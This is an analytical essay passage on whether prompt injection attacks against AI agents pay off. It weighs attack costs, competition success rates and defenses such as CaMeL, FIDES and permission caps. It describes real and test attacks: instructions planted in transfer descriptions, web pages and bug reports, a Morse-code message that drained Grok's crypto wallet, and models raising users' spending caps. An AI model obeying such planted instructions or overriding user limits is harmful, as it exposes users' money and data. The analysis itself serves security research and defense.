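Recognition is even harder when a user's request, such as "do everything on my to-do list", requires the agent to follow instructions in a document. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on agents protected by PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time when the request left the agent to find out what to do in this way, and 17.3% of the time when the user spelled everything out.

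Defenders of the comparison can reply that CAPTCHAs have largely lost this advantage. Motoyama and colleagues warned that a technological breakthrough might reverse the situation, and software now solves most challenges. Sites kept their CAPTCHAs anyway, so the economic case for a partial defense depends on the price of an attack, not on whether the attacker has the harder problem. The price of solving CAPTCHAs stayed predictable partly because human labor had a going rate, but attacks on agents have no such rate. A successful text may take one attempt or thousands to find, and may then work on many users until the developer fixes the weakness.

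Developers can also produce attacks themselves and train against them, as OpenAI does, which gives them some of the attacker's advantage. Google DeepMind's results suggest that stronger models make stronger attackers, and developers usually have the strongest models first. But developers have to find the weaknesses that matter before outsiders do, because an outsider needs only one to succeed.

Another reply is that a defense doesn't have to recognize an attack if it limits what the agent can do. But setting the right limits requires knowing what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues report that on many open-ended requests, Progent and a similar defense, DRIFT, let the agent use only tools that read information. This blocks the attacker's payment but can also block the user's.

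## The first point of disagreement: does an attack cost more than it pays?

Developers who release agents with imperfect defenses expect most attacks to cost more than they earn, while critics expect one success to pay for any number of failures. Both expectations depend on a few quantities, and the break-even test used earlier for spam shows how large those quantities must be for an attack to break even.

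### The break-even point for one attempt

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and pays *V* if it succeeds. An attempt then earns *pV* on average, so it loses money only if *pV* is less than *c*.

Suppose an attempt costs one cent and 1% of attempts succeed, so each success costs $1 on average. The defense deters attackers only if a success is worth less than $1. If a success is worth $5,000, each attempt returns $50 on average, and the attack stays profitable until the success rate falls to 2 in a million.

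Published tests are far from showing a rate that low. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 0.21%, is about 1,000 times too high. In the challenge Willison described, about 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of an assistant. But by the usual statistical rule for a run of failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000. A developer would need to see about 1.5 million attacks fail in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 2 in a million.

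### One search, many targets

An attacker usually has to find a text that works before sending it to anyone. If the search costs *F* and the attacker then aims the text at *N* targets:

profit = *N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*

Suppose the search costs $20,000 and the other values stay the same. Using the same attack each time, the attacker loses about $19,950 with one target, breaks even at about 400, and earns about $480,000 with 10,000.

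The $10,000 CAPTCHA solver in the 2010 example needed 20 million correct answers to pay for itself. The $20,000 attack needs only 400 targets to break even, because each target brings in $50 on average.

Developers can therefore also make attacks unprofitable by blocking a working text before it reaches enough people. In the example, the attacker loses about $5,000 if the developer blocks the text after 300 targets, but gains about $5,000 if the block comes after 500. Mail providers close spam accounts early for the same reason.

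### What a success rate leaves out

In the formula, *p* is the chance that the chosen text works on a given target. Most tests instead measure the share of attempts that succeeded across many different texts, so a rate of 1% may only reflect how hard it is to find a text that works.

The difference is large for an attacker with 10,000 targets. If every text has a 1% chance of working each time, the attacker gets about 100 victims. If one text in 100 works every time and the rest never do, the attacker can test texts at one cent per try, find one that works for about $1, and get 10,000 victims.

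A 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues provides evidence on which case is closer to reality. They later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. When rerun on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. Only 0.5% of the original attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded, so finding a working text improved an attacker's odds from 1 in 200 to about even. At even odds, the $20,000 search in the example pays for itself after about eight targets.

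The reruns used the same conversations as the competition. Real users ask for different things, so a text would probably work less often in their conversations. But if reuse works even moderately well, a lower attack success rate mainly lengthens the search for a working text. Halving the rate from 0.5% to 0.25% doubles the average number of texts an attacker has to try, from 200 to 400, but doesn't necessarily halve what the attacker earns from each target after finding one that works.

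### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't know which company's agent will read it, so *N* also depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another.

Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks carry over mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker with the resources to search for attacks on the strongest model may therefore get an attack on most of the others without searching again.

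Some attacks also worked on many tasks with only small changes. Variants of a single template, built on the claim that the agent is inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant submitted all 63 variants.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar patterns from an earlier month-long contest on the same platform, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Attacks that beat the more resistant models again tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

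The 2025 contest also let participants attack by chatting with the agent directly. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. The 27.1% isn't comparable with the rates of 0.5% to 8.5% in the 2026 competition, which counted individual attempts and generally required the attack to stay hidden from the user.

### When retries are independent

If retries are independent, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed against anyone. Independence is a reasonable approximation when the attacker sends the same text to the same model in the same situation, because only the randomness in the model's output changes between tries.

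It also fits an attacker with a varied set of proven attacks and a weak target. In tests with attacks saved from the 2025 contest, a single try succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. If each try had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99% of the time.

The approximation is poor for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts in the 2026 competition, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the results. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have produced at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants chose what to attack, so uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but many scenarios seem to have been much harder than average.

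*AutoPI* (2026), which compares several automated attackers, found a similar limit. The success rate of one attacker, PIMiner, stopped rising after its 44th attempt, so further retries would have wasted money.

This protects a particular person more than it protects users as a group. Even a persistent attacker may fail against someone whose agent is in one of the hard situations, but an attacker who wants money can switch to people whose agents are in the easy ones.

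### What attempts and searches cost

The competitions give a rough price for human attackers. The 2026 prize pool was $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per success. The 2025 pool was $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. At 15 cents per attempt, finding one attack that works on Claude Opus 4.5 would cost about $30.

These figures probably understate what a criminal would have to pay. Many participants compete for practice or reputation, and in 2026 the average prize money per participant was only $86. They also had information about each task that a real attacker would have to guess.

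Automated searches have been cheap too. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) introduces PIMiner, in which one AI agent works out how to attack another. Access to the target models during the training phase cost about $20. The attacking model, Claude Opus 4.7, would have cost about $115 more, but a subscription covered it.

*AutoPI* budgeted 51 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for all of AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, that is about $150. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, two GPUs produced about 100 attempts a minute. At the same rent, each attempt cost about a tenth of a cent, not counting Anthropic's fees for running the target model.

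All of these budgets are less than 1% of the $20,000 in the example. With a $150 search, the attacker would break even after about three targets. But the budgets leave out the researchers' wages, and a commercial agent may have classifiers and monitors that a test agent lacks. If a specialist needed a month or two to get past those, their wages could easily bring the total to $20,000. *Agent Against Agent* points out that automated attackers trained by trial and error often do poorly on models they didn't train against, so an attacker may also have to pay part of the search cost again when a developer releases a new model.

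Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, could provide a better estimate, because they show what skilled people accept for a working attack on a real product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents in commercial use, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by several AI developers. The report calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. The payment per working attack would be more informative than the total prize pool, since a sponsor can spend the same amount on dozens of cheap attacks as on one expensive one.

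Once an attacker has instructions that work, delivering them costs very little. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report a test in which they planted instructions in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and showed the customer a phishing message. Each new target would have cost an attacker another two cents. Planting instructions on a web page costs even less per target, because one page can reach any number of agents and the agents' users pay for the computing.

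If attacking another target costs nothing, *pV* can't be less than *c* for any success rate above zero. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with game theory. It models attackers who repeatedly choose between attacking and holding back, and shows that when attempts are almost free, a success rate close to zero doesn't by itself make them hold back. It recommends penalties that apply even when an attack fails.

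Such penalties could stop scams with small payoffs, but they would have to be severe to stop scams with large ones. At a 1% success rate and a $5,000 payoff, each attempt would have to cost the attacker more than $50 in fines, lost accounts and other costs. The other options are to make the search more expensive or to stop the attack before it reaches enough people to be profitable.

### What attackers have earned

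The clearest theft by prompt injection so far happened in May 2026. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet that it could control by posting instructions to another AI agent, Bankrbot. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker got Grok to post such an instruction by sending it a message in Morse code. Bankrbot then sent the attacker tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

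The attacker probably kept much less. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the funds went back to Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, and that the rest was in dispute. That leaves at most $30,000 to $40,000. Some details of the method are second-hand, because the attacker deleted the message and CryptoSlate could not review it for *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

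Another incident had confirmed victims but no known profit. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used an AI system to sort bug reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that someone reportedly used prompt injection against this system to get credentials for publishing Cline's software. On February 17, 2026, that person released an altered version that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without users' permission. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline said that OpenClaw wasn't malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data.

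In the Cline attack, the attacker had to fool only one agent, and the normal update process delivered the result to thousands of machines. A malicious version that earned only $10 per download would have made the attacker $40,000.

It also shows that a quick fix can come too late. Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after the security researcher Adnan Khan made it public, but an attacker had probably taken the credentials by then, and one of them still worked on February 17. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker planted instructions on January 28, twelve days before Khan's post, and ran several tests over the next three days. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead describes the attacker as exploiting the flaw eight days after the post.

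In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using an internal AI tool along the way. It is the largest recent theft to involve such a tool, but it isn't evidence about prompt injection, because *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes malware and stolen credentials and doesn't mention planted instructions. The attackers spent five months preparing, which shows how much effort a large enough payoff can justify. A $20,000 search would be no obstacle to attackers pursuing a payoff of that size.

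### Attempts without confirmed victims

Some planted instructions on live websites ask for money, although nobody has shown that they worked outside tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 license key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler, the security company that found the page, tested it on an agent running on 26 different models, and the agent paid when running on four of them. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount the page asked for. A Zscaler researcher suspected that the attacker had kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits.

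Better defenses could make this scam unprofitable. Suppose it cost $500 to build the page and get it into search results. If 15% of visiting agents paid, as in Zscaler's test, the attacker would break even after about 1,100 visits. If 0.6% paid, roughly GPT-6 Astra's rate per attempt, inferred from Gray Swan's test, breaking even would take about 28,000 visits. Few fake documentation pages are likely to get that many visits from agents able to pay.

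Other attackers have asked for more. Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents* reports that in April the security company Forcepoint found ten sets of instructions planted on live sites, including one meant to trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer.

The table applies the break-even test to these amounts, assuming that each attempt costs one cent and ignoring the cost of the search.

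| Payoff per success | The attack loses money below this success rate |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 100 |
| $3 (fake license key) | 1 in 300 |
| $5,000 (attempted PayPal transfer) | 1 in 500,000 |
| $30,000 (low estimate of the disputed part of the Grok theft) | 1 in 3 million |
| $150,000 (low estimate of the whole theft) | 1 in 15 million |

Current defenses are near the limit for the $3 scam and nowhere near it for the others.

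Researchers' demonstrations suggest that larger thefts are possible but don't show what attackers earn. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and raised spending caps in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. No user lost money in those tests.

### Why there are not more attacks

If a one-cent attempt could return $50, we would expect criminals to be planting instructions across the web already. Google searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found mostly pranks, basic experiments and attempts to influence search results, according to a summary on daily.dev. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though security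 researchers had published working examples in 2025.

This is the best evidence so far for the developers' claim that most attackers are opportunists, but it doesn't show that defenses are the reason. There may still be too few agents with access to money for an attacker who plants a page to expect the 400 targets needed to recover a large search cost. In that case, attacks will become more profitable as people give agents more access, even if the success rate stays the same. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study left out social media, where the Grok attack took place, and private email, which an archive of public pages can't include.

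### What the victim loses

The break-even test predicts whether an attacker will profit, but users care about what they lose, which can be very different from what the attacker gains. One of the planted instructions Forcepoint found told agents to delete files. The attacker would have earned nothing, but a victim without backups could have lost years of work.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a simulation of AI agents that trade stocks, shows the same gap in a case where the attacker does want money. Writing a false news item cost less than a cent, and each agent that believed it placed about $16,000 in trades. The attacker could expect to earn only about $10 per agent by trading ahead of them, but a sustained campaign could increase an agent's worst loss by up to 17 percentage points. The $10 is less certain than the $16,000 because the researchers measured the trades but estimated the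 attacker's profit.

An attack can therefore lose money for the attacker and still do the victim serious harm. Suppose a success earns the attacker 50 cents and costs the victim $20,000. If each attempt costs one cent and succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker loses half a cent per attempt on average. If ten people try it once each anyway, out of malice, curiosity or miscalculation, the victim's expected loss is $2,000.

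Some people who plant instructions aren't seeking profit. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud computing business had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agent's operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. The information was presumably worth something to Alibaba, but nobody could calculate the company's break-even point from the price of stolen data. The same is true of a spy or a vindictive former employee. A low success rate may still discourage them because their time and patience are limited, but how long they keep trying depends on how much they want to succeed.

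### Measurements that would settle the question

Attack success rates alone don't show whether attacks pay. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which studies attacks that get chatbots to answer forbidden requests, points out that the usual rate counts a success on the first try the same as one that used the attacker's whole budget. It proposes giving less credit for successes that took more steps, but in its experiments even the slowest success counts for at least 0.8 of an immediate one. An economic test needs the actual number of attempts and the price of each.

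The most useful figure would be the price outsiders charge for a working attack on a commercial agent with all its safeguards on. If the price stayed in the hundreds of dollars, the cost of finding an attack would deter almost nobody. If it reached hundreds of thousands, only attackers with very valuable targets, or a great many targets, could expect to profit.

Someone would also have to measure how often an attack text that works on one user succeeds on others, whose tasks and accounts differ. The reruns from the 2026 competition come closest, but they changed only the model. Developers could repeat them with realistic variation and publish the results without the attacks.

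Only developers can measure how many agents read a new attack before it is blocked. They could plant harmless instructions that they know will work, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many test accounts follow the instructions before the team raises an alarm.

Finally, reports of real incidents should separate what the attacker kept from what the victim lost. The reports on the Grok theft contain enough detail to do this.

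Together these figures would show which attacks can make a profit. Suppose a working attack costs $20,000 and the developer blocks it after 100 agents have read it. To profit, the attacker needs to earn an average of more than $200 per agent. If the attack works on 1% of agents, its one success must be worth more than $20,000, so most users have little to fear from attackers who want money. If it works on half of them, each success only needs to be worth just over $400.

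## The second point of disagreement: can the damage from one success be limited?

If hijacking an agent could never cost its user more than a few dollars, an imperfect filter would be easy to justify. Websites accept imperfect CAPTCHAs for much the same reason, since one fake account does little harm and the site can close it. Developers and critics disagree about whether an agent can be limited this tightly and still be worth using.

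### Why a fake account is easier to contain

A spam account does its harm a little at a time. Suppose a mail provider closes one after 100 messages. The recipients have some junk to delete, and the spammer has only just earned back the 0.1 cents that the CAPTCHA solution cost. The provider can wait for evidence because the hundredth message does no more harm than the first.

A hijacked agent can do all its harm in one action. It can email a folder of contracts to a stranger, and nobody can get them back. The user can replace a stolen password but not a stolen medical history. A bank will sometimes reverse a disputed card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is normally final unless the recipient returns the money.

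Mistakes by the defender also do more harm. Suspending a hijacked agent cuts off a customer who did nothing wrong, while closing a spammer's account hurts nobody else. A second defense for an agent therefore has to intervene before the harmful action or make that action reversible.

### Ways to make a success worth less

The simplest limit is to give the agent fewer permissions. An agent that summarizes mail doesn't need to send any, and one that books flights doesn't need to read bank statements. But somebody has to decide in advance what each task requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

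A spending cap limits how much an attacker can steal, as long as the agent can't change it. In the Cornell Tech and Yale tests, nine of ten models raised their users' spending caps, so the bank or card issuer has to enforce the cap. A cap protects each user better than it deters attackers, because an attacker who reaches 10,000 agents with $50 caps can still take $500,000. Limits on the number of messages do little to protect secrets, since one message can contain the secret.

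Delaying an irreversible action gives the user or a monitor time to cancel it. For example, outgoing mail and payments could wait for an hour. This only works if someone checks within the hour, and the delay rules out tasks that depend on speed, such as buying concert tickets.

The user can also give the agent its own mailbox and a prepaid card, so that an attacker can take only what the user has put there. But an agent with an empty mailbox can't find last year's invoice, so the user has to do part of the work by choosing what to hand over.

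### Whether people read approval requests

Approval requests seem to avoid these drawbacks, because the agent can do anything the user approves. But they limit the damage only if users notice the bad requests.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company's experiment is more direct evidence, because only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking less often would help, but 17% is still poor. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with a classifier.

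People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

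Another group in the study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and reading private information. The group blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Only 16 of the rules were "never", the only setting that firmly limits the agent. None of the actions were attacks, and people may have welcomed some of them.

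Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain the information a person would need to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the recipient and file name look right.

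Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge such requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. The approval rate fell to 32.5% when they could also see the user's original instruction and a full log, and to 24.2% when the screen showed the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the screen that showed the consequence.

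Half the requests in that study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Real attacks are much rarer, so people have less reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, and they caught a far smaller share, although their task was also different.

One response is to require approval only for the few actions that matter most. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes that an agent read non-sensitive data freely, ask for a light confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and get multi-factor approval for irreversible acts such as wire transfers. The paper doesn't report testing these tiers on an agent. Even if they work, approval makes a large loss less likely but doesn't make it smaller.

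### Limits that don't depend on the model

Like the NCSC, Microsoft tells designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. The strongest limits therefore remove abilities, or combinations of them, instead of trying to make the model use them safely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, names three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
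- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker is trying to use to steal the contents of a mailbox. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's text never reaches it. It could work in a test environment with no private data to steal. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

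Within the last option, a list of trusted recipients works however persuasive the planted text is, but a check by a person has the same weaknesses as approval requests. Meta itself warns that a user may confirm blindly. It also says that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer.

OpenAI offers a similar limit in ChatGPT through an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. It restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that, according to OpenAI, no live request leaves its network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that a planted instruction can still influence the model, but that the setting closes the usual routes for sending data out. OpenAI says some risk remains, for example through apps the user has connected. The setting also removes agent mode and deep research. OpenAI considers Lockdown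 Mode unnecessary for most users.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep more of the agent's usefulness. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, to use one language model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting:

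1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
4. The interpreter tags the address to show that it came from the email. Such tags, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it.
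5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If the address isn't one the user trusts, it can ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. But the instruction can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the policy check is meant to catch.

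The protection makes the agent less useful. In an early result given by Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the standard test set. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a set of professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If this trend continues, the loss will shrink as models improve.

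But they ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures don't include the effect of checking Bob's address. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information, one of which could leak a secret one bit at a time over repeated runs. They built their own system and proved its core security properties with a computer proof checker. With its checks on, it did about as well as CaMeL did without them, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

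CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants and another sent messages. A coordinating agent passed the messaging agent a summary that contained a planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the instruction as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Their fix, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, stopped every attack in their tests but lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average. However, the attacks were weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defense.

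Agents that work through a screen, such as browser agents, are harder to protect this way. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add actions to the plan but could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead it to a malicious site.

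Developers can already use a related design called FIDES. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had added the system to its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content from one tool to the next. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, but both systems hide tool outputs from the planning model.

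### One email agent, three ways

Suppose an attacker spends $150 to find a planted instruction that gets past an email agent's filter. The instruction works on half the agents that read it, and each delivery costs one cent. A better filter makes such an instruction 100 times harder to find, raising the search cost to $15,000.

Suppose the agent behind the filter can read the user's whole mailbox and write to anyone. One successful attack can then expose every message and, through password-reset emails, the user's other accounts. If a success is worth $5,000 to the attacker, then on average the attacker recovers the $150 spent on the search once a single agent has read the instruction. With the better filter, about six agents have to read it. The filter's success rate matters a great deal to the user because nothing else protects the mailbox, but even a hundredfold improvement doesn't make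 the attack unprofitable.

With the same filter but capped permissions, the agent sees only the past week's mail, and ordinary software hides login codes and reset links from it. It can send five short messages a day, only to people the user has written to before. At worst, one successful attack could send five misleading messages in the user's name and leak some of the week's mail to someone the user knows. That would be a nuisance for most people but could be serious for a lawyer.

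If a success is now worth 50 cents to the attacker, the instruction has to reach 625 agents to repay the $150 search against the weaker filter, or 62,500 agents to repay the $15,000 search against the better one. If the developer blocks the instruction after 1,000 agents have read it, the attacker makes $90 against the weaker filter and loses about $14,800 against the better one, so the filter's success rate decides whether the attack is profitable.

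Separating the model that reads the inbox from the one that can send mail limits the damage. The first model summarizes mail and writes drafts, but only the user can send those drafts. The second can act on requests such as "Tell Bob I'll be late" because it sees only what the user types. The mail program also refuses to load images from addresses that the first model supplies, since such an address could carry stolen data. At worst, a successful injection produces a false summary, perhaps one that leaves out a contract deadline, or a bad draft that the user sends without reading. The filter's success rate still affects how often that happens, but the planted text can't send the mailbox to anyone by itself. But the agent also can't answer incoming mail overnight.

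The filter works like a CAPTCHA only in the capped version, where it adds a cost that the attacker can't earn back before another defense acts. A CAPTCHA does this to spammers when the mail provider closes their accounts early. With full access, the attacker earns the cost back almost at once.

### Whether enough useful agents can be capped

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that these designs rule out too much. It argues that useful agents often have to change their plans based on what they find, and sometimes have to follow outside instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so a defense can score well there by sticking to its first plan.

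Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that require it. With no defense, three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of them. With CaMeL, they completed none, and no attacks succeeded. DRIFT, which can revise its plan, let the same models complete 30% to 37%, while attacks succeeded about 1% to 3% of the time.

The zero is limited evidence against CaMeL because Li and colleagues used older models and chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which a real agent could do when its plan ran out. Their result shows that CaMeL can't do this kind of work unattended, but it doesn't show how much of the work people want from agents is like this.

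Other researchers consider the loss of generality a worthwhile trade. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven authors whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Meta takes a position in between. It expects that some popular uses won't fit its rule easily, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is impractical.

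Developers could settle much of this with records they already have. They could randomly sample the tasks people give their agents and count how many need, in a single session, untrusted text, private data and permission to act without asking the user. They could then rerun the sample under the capped designs, with adaptive attackers trying to cause the largest loss each design allows. If nine in ten tasks still worked and the losses stayed small, full access would be hard to defend as a default. If half the tasks failed, users would probably turn the limits off.
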